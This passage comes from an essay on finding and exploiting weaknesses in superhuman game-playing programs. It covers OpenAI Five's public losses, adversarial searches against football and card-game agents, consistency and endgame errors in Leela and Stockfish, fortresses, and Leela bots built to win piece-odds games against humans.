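Self-play had fixed at least one weakness of this kind. Two days before the debut, a new version began losing health early in the game, which lured copies of itself into attacking too aggressively. With more self-play, the program learned to counter this trick. But self-play can only correct mistakes that the copies exploit, and they evidently hadn't learned to lead creeps around the map.

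### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game, in which a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes two restrictions. Players chose from 17 heroes instead of 117 and could not use certain items that let one player control several units.

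This program didn't search ahead either. It lost its live matches against professionals in 2018, but after eight times as much training it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019, according to OpenAI (2019). It had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private. Berner and colleagues call it superhuman, which is reasonable when its opponents have little experience of playing it. We don't know whether the best teams could have learned to beat it. OG's N0tail thought it had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision (which parts of the map each team can see). In an interview that Irpan quotes, he predicted that OG would win "very very reliably" if the team could play 50 games against it.

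OpenAI opened its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, to the public for four days to find out whether anyone could exploit it. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had begun. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

Berner and colleagues report that 29 teams shared the 42 human wins. One team won ten of them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 teams won only once.

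ONE Esports describes how the most successful team won ten games in a row. Its players avoided group fights and attacked along one of the map's three main paths. They killed the program's creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. The program was slow to defend its Ancient, so the team bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed.

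This was a transferable strategy, not a memorised win. Luck cannot explain the result, because a team with the average 1% chance of winning a completed game would win ten in a row about once in 10^20 attempts. Teams could keep using whatever had worked because OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out.

Few others managed to copy the plan, although players shared the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came in the 459th game, and even the teams that won at least once won 24% of their games. The 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500. In 2017, OpenAI had said that 58% of Dota players were rated below 3,000, so most of the winners were very strong. Greg Brockman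 of OpenAI said that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The plan behind the ten-win streak may have needed a good team, so the streak doesn't contradict him.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is weaker evidence. OpenAI notes that it beat good professionals in private and then lost its live match. But Berner and colleagues describe its play as professional-level, and a professional can beat an equal opponent without finding a particular weakness. We also can't tell from one loss whether other players could have won the same way. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of programs, some of which learned to beat particular others, so its training already included something like adversaries.

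### Searching for situations that a football program handles badly

A computer can also look for weaknesses by changing the starting position instead of training an opponent. Samvelyan (2024) did this in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, using a method called MADRID to find weaknesses in TiZero, the leading program for simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, but the best program for this simulation isn't necessarily superhuman.

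In MADRID, a situation is a list of coordinates for the ball and the 20 players who aren't goalkeepers. The method divides the field into 160 cells and groups situations by which cell the ball is in. For each cell, it stores the situation found so far in which TiZero does worst compared with another program. Samvelyan compared TiZero with 48 earlier versions of itself and three simple built-in programs.

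The search starts from random situations. At each step, it takes a stored situation, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and calculates

regret = V(r, t) − V(t, t)

Here t is TiZero and r is the program used for comparison. V(a, b) is 1 if a scores against b, −1 if b scores against a, and 0 if neither scores within 128 time steps (a full game has 3,000). The second term corrects for situations that are easy for any attacker. If both r and TiZero would score against TiZero, the regret is zero. MADRID keeps the new situation if its cell is empty or holds a situation with lower regret.

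In random situations the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was stronger than all 51 other programs. But in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, the weaker program did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored within the 128 steps. Some of the regret estimates are probably too high, because each is an average of only four attempts in a game with random outcomes, and the search keeps the highest estimates.

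TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes scored own goals. But MADRID had placed every player on the field, so an opponent in a real match would first have to create a similar situation.

One of TiZero's errors would be easier to exploit. Its players always sprint, and they try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one situation, an opponent who ran slowly with the ball got past three defenders and scored. A human could try running slowly in any match, without arranging the other players first. Samvelyan's result suggests this might work, but the situations were chosen because TiZero failed in them.

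### Equal results against each other, unequal results against an attacker

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compares two programs for *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game designed for AI competitions. Each player has a hidden hand and a shuffled deck, so at the start of a battle the opponent's cards could be arranged in about 2^101 ways. One program is the competition champion, ByteRL, which chooses its moves without search. Rubin built the other, which does search. It generates possible hands and decks for the opponent, plans a whole turn, and simulates one turn in reply. It then picks the plan with the best average result.

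Under the official time limit, Rubin's program was almost equal to ByteRL, winning 51.35% of 10,000 games against it. With its search switched off, Rubin's program won only 26.8%.

Rubin then trained an attacker against each program, using a published method, and got these results:

| Victim | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's win rate against the victim |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
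| Search program, 16 invented hands and decks | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search program, 64 invented hands and decks | 56.6% | 69.3% |

ByteRL and the 16-sample program seem equally strong, but the attacker did 28 percentage points better against ByteRL. Perfect play by both sides would average 50% in this game, so ByteRL's exploitability is at least 0.40 and the 16-sample program's is at least 0.12. A better attacker might narrow the gap between these lower bounds.

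The table's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the search programs knew which cards were in the opponent's deck during the attacks. The 50.5% result came from a version that didn't know the deck and used 64 samples. When it did know the deck, Rubin's program won 59.6% against ByteRL, so the version under attack may have been the stronger player. Rubin trained only one attacker per victim and didn't attack the same network with its search switched off. Search probably made the program harder to exploit, but we can't tell how much of the 28 points came from search rather than the extra information. Rubin also doesn't describe how the attackers won, so a human couldn't copy them from the paper.

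### Which games give humans an opening

People found it easiest to exploit the one-on-one Dota program, which didn't search. Thousands of teams played OpenAI Five over four days and produced one long winning streak against it. KataGo does search, and people needed help from a program trained to beat it. We would expect this order if search removes the weaknesses that people find most easily, as it largely did with KataGo's early passing.

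Dota also has features that make good play hard to learn in training. Berner and colleagues estimate that a typical game involves about 20,000 decisions, each with at least 8,000 possible actions. By comparison, they give about 80 moves for a chess game, with around 35 options per move, and 150 for a Go game, with around 250 options per move. Dota players see only part of the map, so a program has to guess what its opponents are doing in the rest of it. There are so many combinations of heroes, items and hidden movements that training misses many situations a human can deliberately create.

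Chess gives a human fewer weaknesses of this kind to exploit. Both players see the whole board, and a tactical mistake usually loses material within a few moves, soon enough for the engine's search to find it. Search helps less when a mistake is punished much later, as with KataGo's rings and Kasparov's plan against X3D Fritz. A human trying to beat a chess engine with a learned strategy would therefore do better to look for slow plans than for quick traps.

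## Where today's chess engines make mistakes, and how often they lose

A slow plan can beat an engine only if the engine misjudges the positions the plan leads to. No stronger player exists to check Stockfish's or Leela's scores, but researchers can look for pairs of scores that contradict each other. In simple endgames, they can also compare an engine's moves with exact solutions.

### Scores that contradict each other

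*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares Leela's scores for positions that should have the same value. Swapping the White and Black pieces, along with the player to move, doesn't change the outcome. Neither does rotating or reflecting the board when there are no pawns or castling, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction. The score should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move. It should hardly change after Leela's own first choice, because the score should already reflect good play by both sides.

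Leela used 400 visits per move. Its scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 equals a quarter of a point in the expected result.

| Check | Pairs tested | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
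| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The rotated boards were artificial: each side had the same four pieces, placed at random. The other checks used positions from master games, and a few of the errors there were serious. In one game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, White could checkmate, and Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%.

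Longer searches reduced the contradictions. With one visit, 11.2% of the scores changed by more than 0.25 after Leela's recommended move. With 400 visits, 0.2% did, and with 3,200 visits, 0.03% did, or about one position in 3,300. The decline is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If this trend continued to a million visits, about one position in 600,000 would show a change that large, but nobody seems to have tested this.

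Fluri and colleagues found more of the large errors with a genetic algorithm than with random sampling. The algorithm keeps the positions with the biggest contradictions, alters them slightly and repeats the process. With Leela at 1,600 visits, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random pawnless positions and in 0.2 to 0.5% of those from the algorithm. However, the algorithm could place the pieces anywhere, while a human has to reach a position by playing moves.

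A chess player objected in an online comment that Leela might not be superhuman with so few visits. On the player's own computer, Leela found the winning move in one position and in its mirror image after about 12,000 visits, which took a few seconds. After a private exchange with one of the researchers, the player accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of visits, though probably not with one. Still, an error that disappears after a few seconds is of little use against Leela at full strength.

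Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four checks. To match Leela's strength at 400 visits, it had to search 81,000 positions, which Stockfish 18 can do in about a sixth of a millisecond on the best hardware. Between 0.8 and 1.8% of its scores differed by more than 0.5. These figures exaggerate the problem, because Stockfish's estimated chance of winning can reach 100% before it has found a forced mate. With 4.1 million positions to search, Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation gave contradictory scores less often than the neural network. With 81,000, it did about as badly or worse, so the extra search probably explains most of its advantage.

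Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) applied it to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found contradictions under every rule they tried. But Stockfish searched only 10 plies ahead, and many of the positions were random. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) got the same results with the same settings in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. When they repeated the test on 21,000 positions from Lichess games at a depth of 20 plies, contradictions of more than about 0.3 pawns almost vanished.

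Some large contradictions remained at particular depths. In a position from one of Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead at depth 20, but put the same side 2.17 pawns ahead on the mirrored board. From depth 25 onwards, the two scores agreed. Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the contradictions disappeared beyond some depth.

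Many of the shallow contradictions came from the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Mirroring the board changes that order, which changes the lines that Stockfish examines or cuts short. Forcing the same order on both boards removed 95% of the differences in random positions at a depth of ten. At a depth of 20, it completely removed only 10% of the differences, but most of the rest were negligible or occurred in positions that were already won.

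A human could do little with errors like these. They depend on an arbitrary detail of the program and can vanish at the next ply, so they don't point to a type of position worth aiming for.

### Mistakes in solved endgames

Databases called endgame tablebases contain the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, so researchers can use them to count an engine's mistakes. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on 20.6 million four-piece positions. Without search, a strong network chose a move that changed the result in 47,581 of them, or 0.23%. With a search of 400 visits, it did so in 714, about one in 29,000. In three-piece endgames, 400 visits were enough for perfect play.

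One of their examples shows how a search can make a mistake and later correct it. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one square from becoming a queen. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which gives check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5, but only draws by moving it to c3.

Leela's policy gave the drawing move, c3, a probability of 32%, compared with 28% for each winning move. The network also gave c3 a higher value (0.91) than the winning move d3 (0.85), so the search spent most of its visits on the wrong move. The average value of d3 caught up only after about 6,000 visits, and Leela didn't choose a winning move until about 12,000.

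The distance to checkmate also mattered. In endgames with a queen against a rook, a search of 400 visits corrected every mistake when the result was only a few moves away. The remaining errors all came in positions where the win, or the loss after a wrong move, took much longer. The network alone also made more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions have. Leela may get too little practice with such positions, and Wu gives the same explanation for KataGo's trouble with rings.

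Sadmine and colleagues compared Leela with Stockfish in endgames of three to five pieces, with both engines set to a rating of 2850. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of Stockfish's errors looked elementary, such as failing to choose a winning move with a queen and a rook against a single pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of those cases. Because of the rating setting, these figures don't show how often either engine errs at full strength.

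These mistakes would be hard to exploit in a match, since engines can look up the answers in databases. Tournament organisers use the same databases to end games early. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), 34% of the games in that final ended this way.

### Fortresses and trapped pieces

More search helps less against fortresses. The stronger side has extra material but cannot break through, so nearly every line the engine examines ends with the extra material still on the board. The draw may not appear until the fifty-move rule applies, which can be 100 plies away.

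*Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on AlphaZero, includes a position where White saves the game by letting Black make a new queen:

1.Bxf6+ exf6 2.h4 b2 3.Kg2 b1=Q 4.Kf2

White has given up a bishop for a pawn, and Black has an extra queen. White then moves the knight to e2 and holds the draw behind a locked chain of pawns.

Stockfish ran into a fortress in a game against Leela in April 2025. Stockfish had White, with a rook for a bishop and a pawn, an attack on Black's king, and another pawn about to fall. According to McShane, it rated the position as essentially a certain win. The game continued as follows, where R is a rook:

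47...Qxf5 48.exf5 Bf6 49.Kc1 Kf8 50.Kd1 Re7

Leela gave up its queen, and White's queen and rooks had no square through which to enter Black's position. Over the next 32 moves, Stockfish brought its rooks to e1 and e4 and its queen to f3, while Leela walked its king to d8 and put a knight on f8. Stockfish then tried to break in with a rook sacrifice:

83.Rxe5 Rxe5 84.Rxe5 Bxe5

White then advanced a pawn to f7, one square from promotion, but Leela still covered every square the queen needed. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

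*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes another fortress that Leela built against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored itself seven pawns ahead, and its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. The paper's largest network, without search, put the chance of a draw at 76%. Current engines still have this problem. The forum thread *Fortress here?* (2026) shows a possible fortress that Reckless scored at 3.54 pawns in Black's favour. Reckless reached the season 29 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) against Stockfish.

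A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong move. A column in Business Standard discusses a locked position by the physicist Roger Penrose in which Black is far ahead in material but cannot make progress. Engines of the time scored it as winning for Black, but when they played White, they correctly moved back and forth and drew.

A trapped piece is more promising for someone who wants to win, because the opponent is in effect playing without it. Monroe and Chalmers give an example from a rapid tournament in which Leela, playing Black, advanced a pawn to b4 and shut in Stockfish's rook on b3. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions but didn't score its own side below zero until several moves later, and it lost the game.

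To check that the trap was what mattered, Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which gave the rook a way out. Their network's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 40% to 17%, although Black was now a pawn better off. Even in the original position, the network gave a draw a higher probability than a Black win.

Misjudging trapped pieces is the kind of weakness Bronstein exploited in Hitech in 1993, and a human could recognise it without much calculation. But the evidence is a single game, played by an older version of Stockfish. Monroe and Chalmers also trained the Leela network that won the game, so they had reason to choose examples in which their network did better than Stockfish. The weakness would count as recurring only if Stockfish made the same mistake in many games.

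### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move and may use any engine. Almost all of their top games now end in draws. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. When Tani (2026) wrote *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 54% of the final's games had finished, all of them drawn. The remaining games could still produce a winner.

The 32nd final, which ended in October 2022, had 119 draws in 136 games. According to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding that player's games, 116 of 120 (97%) were drawn. Those 13 losses are probably weak evidence about engines, because a contributor to another thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, checked a couple of them with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even.

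Draws were much less common in correspondence chess before engines. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, reports that only 25.9% of games in the first world championship were drawn. Hans Berliner, who named the horizon effect, won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to the article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. By contrast, Jon Edwards won the 32nd on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws.

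Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, writes that engines still "fall short in positions that involve long–term planning within fixed structures", especially as the opening ends. He credits human ideas, checked by computer, for the new moves and long manoeuvres in his recent games. This agrees with the evidence from fortresses and from Kasparov's win over X3D Fritz. But even Edwards, a world champion who knew about this weakness and had strong engines to help him exploit it, won only two games out of 16.

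These results make an easy exploit less likely, because correspondence players have the motive and the time to look for one, but they don't rule one out. The opponent is a human who can overrule the engine or compare it with another, so a trick that works against Stockfish alone might fail in these games. Players may also have missed an exploit, just as professional Go players missed the cyclic attack.

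Organisers have started looking for other ways to separate the players. A comment on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes a correspondence tournament, started in November 2025, that scores a drawn game 3–1 if one side finishes ahead in material and 2–2 otherwise. A contributor to the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* points out that another tournament uses unbalanced openings like those in engine tournaments.

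### Draws in engine tournaments

Draws are much rarer in TCEC, which uses unbalanced openings to avoid them, as The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains. Stockfish and Leela drew 47% of their games in the season 27 final. They played each opening twice, with the colours reversed, and had almost no freedom to avoid it.

Comparing the two games of a pair helps separate an engine's mistakes from the effect of the opening. If perfect play from the opening wins for White, each engine can win its game with White, and the pair ends 1–1 without either engine making a losing mistake. But if one engine wins both games, the other must have lost at least once from a position that wasn't already lost.

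Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing the new version against the old one, which produces very large samples. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026) gives the results of one such test, with 142,404 pairs of fast games between two almost identical versions:

| Result of the pair | Number of pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One version won both games | 704 | 0.5% |
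| One win and one draw | 64,330 | 45.2% |
| Level, with two draws or one win each | 77,370 | 54.3% |

About 51% of the individual games had a winner, but one version won both games in only one of the 202 pairs. The pairs with one win and one draw also contain at least one mistake, since perfect play would give White the same result in both games. We can't tell which game the mistake was in. The loser made a losing mistake if the opening was balanced, but if the opening was already winning for one side, the engine in the drawn game may only have missed a win.

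Stockfish therefore made a losing mistake in at least 0.5% of these pairs, and probably in many more. These were fast games, and the results don't show whether the mistakes had anything in common. A human starting from the normal position would also have to reach an unbalanced position without help from the organisers.

### Whether chess has been solved

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have solved the full game of chess. A weak solution would give each side a strategy that guarantees the best possible result from the starting position. A strong solution would give the result of every position, as tablebases do for positions with up to seven pieces. The correspondence results are further evidence that perfect play leads to a draw.

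*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) weakly solves a smaller version of chess, played on a five-by-five board, by giving strategies for White and Black that each force at least a draw. To find them, the researchers adapted Stockfish to the small board and noticed that it sometimes scored completely equal positions as six pawns better for one side, mainly because the pawns block each other almost at once. This version of Stockfish had no neural network, but its errors resemble the fortress errors of later engines.

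A weak solution of full chess would give a human a way to avoid losing, if they could remember it. It wouldn't necessarily help them beat Stockfish, because a strategy that guarantees a draw might not lead to positions the engine finds difficult.

### Do chess players form cycles?

If a human beat Stockfish with a learned strategy but lost to ordinary grandmasters, the three would form a cycle like that of KataGo, its adversary and human players in Go. Theorists have suggested that many games have more cycles among average players than among very weak or very strong ones. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for this pattern in over a billion human games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS.

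They divided players into rating bands and calculated each band's average score against every other. Let A be a table in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if band i did better than band j in their games and 0 otherwise. The number of three-band cycles that pass through band i is then

(A³)ᵢᵢ

This entry counts the three-band cycles in which band i beats a second band, the second beats a third, and the third beats band i.

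Cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and became rarer above and below that range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players in that range face many styles that counter one another, which may be why so many of them stop improving. If the decline above 1700 continued up to engine ratings, cycles involving Stockfish would be rare.

The data can't establish that. The table records only which band did better, so a tiny difference caused by chance counts as much as a large one. When two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with the result predicted by Elo ratings. Elo predictions always favour the higher-rated band, so they cannot form cycles by themselves. Very strong players are few and have more of these gaps, which could explain some of the decline at the top.

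Each rating band also averages over many people, so if one 1500-rated player had found a way to beat 2500-rated players, it would barely change the band's average. The same analysis of Go players would probably have missed the cyclic attack. The games were also between humans, so they contain no evidence about what beats Stockfish.

### From a misjudged position to a won game

No published adversary has beaten a strong chess engine, and the errors above suggest why one would be hard to find. A human would have to reach a position that the engine misjudges, get it to make a losing mistake there, keep it from detecting the danger until it is too late, and finish the game without losing the advantage. A human who succeeds at each step 80% of the time would win only 41% of games. To win 86%, they would need to succeed about 96% of the time at each step.

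The engine chooses half the moves, so unless it is forced, it will enter a bad position only if it overrates that position. Stockfish overrated its attack against Leela's fortress, just as KataGo overrates its rings. A position that the engine underrates is much harder to reach, because the engine will avoid it whenever it can. Nearly all correspondence chess games are drawn, which suggests that a well-prepared opponent can usually avoid such positions.

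The engine's mistake must also be serious enough to lose the game. From the normal starting position, which is probably a draw, a fortress only helps the human avoid losing. Stockfish's misjudgement of Leela's queen sacrifice turned a win into a draw if Stockfish was winning beforehand, but it didn't change the result if the position was already a draw. Nakamura won from a blocked position because Rybka damaged its own position to avoid a draw. Stockfish also gave up material to open Leela's fortress, but it kept enough to draw.

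Go favours the attacker more than chess does because it has almost no draws, so any mistake that changes the result turns a win into a loss. Capturing a large ring of stones can also make up for a bad position elsewhere. In chess, a player who falls behind usually has fewer pieces to carry out the plan, and may be checkmated before it works.

The last difficulty is how far ahead chess engines search. KataGo lost to traps in which its last chance to save the ring came, on average, about eight moves before the capture. A chess player interviewed by Martin and colleagues said that a good computer reaches a depth of 30 plies, or 15 moves by each side, within seconds. Stockfish doesn't examine every line that far, so it can still miss a shorter trap, but it usually won't miss a forced loss of material. The human needs a problem that doesn't lead to a loss of material for many moves, such as a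 piece with no way back into play.

The time it takes to build the trap matters too. In Go, KataGo can help complete a ring over dozens of moves. A blocked chess position can also take a long time to exploit, but the engine can often keep the position open with a single exchange or pawn move. The human would need a structure that Stockfish enters without being forced, that it cannot easily reopen, and that gives the human real winning chances.

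Researchers could test the trapped-rook weakness by having the current Stockfish defend that position against Leela many times. If Stockfish regularly lost, they could start the games ten moves earlier, then twenty, and see how often it still let the rook get trapped. They would also need to test other trapped pieces, because Stockfish might misjudge only that one position. If it kept losing pieces this way from ordinary openings, a human would have a plan worth studying.

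## Engines that give humans piece odds

Someone who trapped one of Stockfish's rooks would still have to win the game with effectively an extra rook. Games at piece odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces, show how hard that is. By December 2025, people had played more than a million of these games against versions of Leela on Lichess.

### Ordinary Stockfish without a queen

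In 2023, an amateur who estimated their own rating at about 1100 played Stockfish 14 at Lichess's highest computer level. From the normal starting position, the Elo formula gives such a player about one point in a million games. Extra material changed the results completely:

| Stockfish starts without | The amateur's results |
|---|---|
| A queen | Won 9 of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| A rook | Lost about 20 games before the first draw, then needed about 30 more to win one |
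| A knight | Lost every game |

The extra rook helped less than the extra bishops because a rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game. The amateur therefore had to survive the opening with almost no practical advantage.

The amateur planned to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. With a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points to the engine's 30, or 30% more. If they exchange all their knights and bishops, the player has 27 points to 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left for tactics.

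Ordinary engines are poor at preventing this. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so when every move loses, it does little to favor the one a human is most likely to answer wrongly. M Ansari, who once used stonewalls against older engines, found full-strength Stockfish easy to beat when it played without its queen, but described a Leela bot trained for the same handicap as "a totally different ball game" in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

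### Training Leela on human mistakes

The first Leela odds bot, in early 2024, used an ordinary network with a contempt setting that made it treat its opponent as weaker. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that this suits odds games, where keeping the tension matters much more than playing the best moves. The side that is behind may even have to give up a few more pawns to get winning chances.

Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps. Two contributors, Larry Kaufman and Kolby Mcgowan, describe the project in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on home computers and tunes their settings. The team starts with a strong Leela network and has it play 100,000 to 500,000 games, a piece or more down, against networks that imitate human players. The two sides never swap colours, so the Leela network learns to predict human replies from one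 colour and odds play from the other.

This is close to how DeepMind trained its adversaries, except that the victim here is a model of people. The bots so play something like a learned best response to humans in general. They don't adapt to individual opponents, although *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a future version could study a player's past games.

A best response to human players includes moves that a strong engine would punish. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a bot retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, and choosing pawn structures that few humans have experience with. As the article points out, this makes the bots exploitable in turn, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays paper can be beaten with scissors.

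The bots' search also had to change. With an ordinary search, they played worse if they examined too many positions, because they found the refutations of their own tricks. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by limiting how well the search lets the opponent play. On the bot's own turns, the search works as usual. On the opponent's turns, it works as usual only for the first L visits to a position. After that, it picks each reply a at random with probability

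P(a) = n(a) / L

where n(a) is the number of those first L visits that went to a. Suppose L is 5, and the search tries a natural but losing reply four times and the refutation once. The search will go on giving the losing reply a probability of 80%, however long it runs. An ordinary search would move nearly all its visits to the refutation and abandon the trap.

Joshi tested both searches without a queen against the same opponent:

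| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

According to Joshi, the new search added about 150 rating points against humans online. Mcgowan says a later version mixes in some ordinary search to prevent blunders, but its search still eventually leads it to reject its own tricks. One proposed remedy, taken from the attack on KataGo, is to have the network that models the human run its own search for each reply.

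### Results against strong players

In the table below, the time limit is the number of minutes the human had for the whole game plus the seconds added per move. The bots usually moved within a second or two.

| Date | Human | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
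| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

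The specialised networks seem to have made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Navara scored 4½ out of 6 in the 3+2 games against an ordinary network with its contempt setting on, while Liang scored 2 out of 10 against a specialised network.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the unofficial Lenderman match. In three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters, the engine Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten.

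Benjamin, the anti-computer specialist who later worked on Deep Blue, won his match by taking the first two games. According to Kaufman, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), the team raised the bot's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move after the third game, and Benjamin drew or lost the rest. Five games are too few to show that the extra search was the reason. The bot didn't yet have search-contempt, so it would probably be a harder opponent today.

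In faster games, even the best players have hardly any chance of winning at knight odds. Kaufman wrote in April 2025 that players from the world's top 50 had played about 180 blitz games against the bot without winning one. Nakamura played 16 games against it the following month and won only the first (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*).

An extra rook helped Nakamura less than he expected. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gives Nakamura's record as two wins, five draws and seven losses, although he had White in eight of the 14 games. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) estimates that having White instead of Black is worth about 100 rating points in odds games, more than in ordinary chess.

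The Jerusalem event is the best test at a slow time limit. Organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and took measures against cheating, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The humans who played at rook odds had an average rating of 2166. They won five games, drew eight and lost 18, although the bot played at blitz speed on up to 12 boards at once. From this and other results, the project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to score 50% at rook odds in classical chess, and about 2600 at knight odds. These estimates may be a little low because many of the players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

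Extra time helps humans a great deal. In blitz at rook odds, the bot performed at a rating of about 2909 against top-50 grandmasters. In Jerusalem, where players had 90 minutes, it performed at 2321. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Christopher Whittington (2026) argues that blitz results prove little because people make simple oversights at that speed. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. Whittington's objection is valid for the blitz scores, but it doesn't explain why the players in Jerusalem still lost more than half their games.

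Whittington was objecting to a challenge Kaufman had launched earlier in March 2026. It offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. After 300 games with three minutes per player and no added time, Leela had scored over 86% against the strongest entrants. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 further games by international masters and grandmasters. Only Xiong finished with a winning record, and the next best score was Felix Xie's 25–32.

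A second challenge, with Leela missing both knights, began on 21 March 2026. There seems to be no published result. International master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten that bot convincingly in test games with an extra second per move, which the challenge didn't allow.

### Exchanging pieces and keeping the position simple

Exchanging pieces, the 2023 amateur's plan, is also the standard advice against the odds bots, but the bots try to avoid exchanges. Kaufman points out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Humans often have to accept bad exchanges to force any. Ansari recommends trading a bishop for a knight without hesitation, offering a rook for a bishop, and even giving up the queen for less than its value if the remaining position is simple and still winning.

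The five rook-odds wins in Jerusalem came from this approach. The winners simplified into winning endgames, and all of them scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90 to 92%. Winners tend to score high anyway, because a player who is far ahead often has several good moves, but the figures still suggest that a human must make few errors to win, even with an extra rook.

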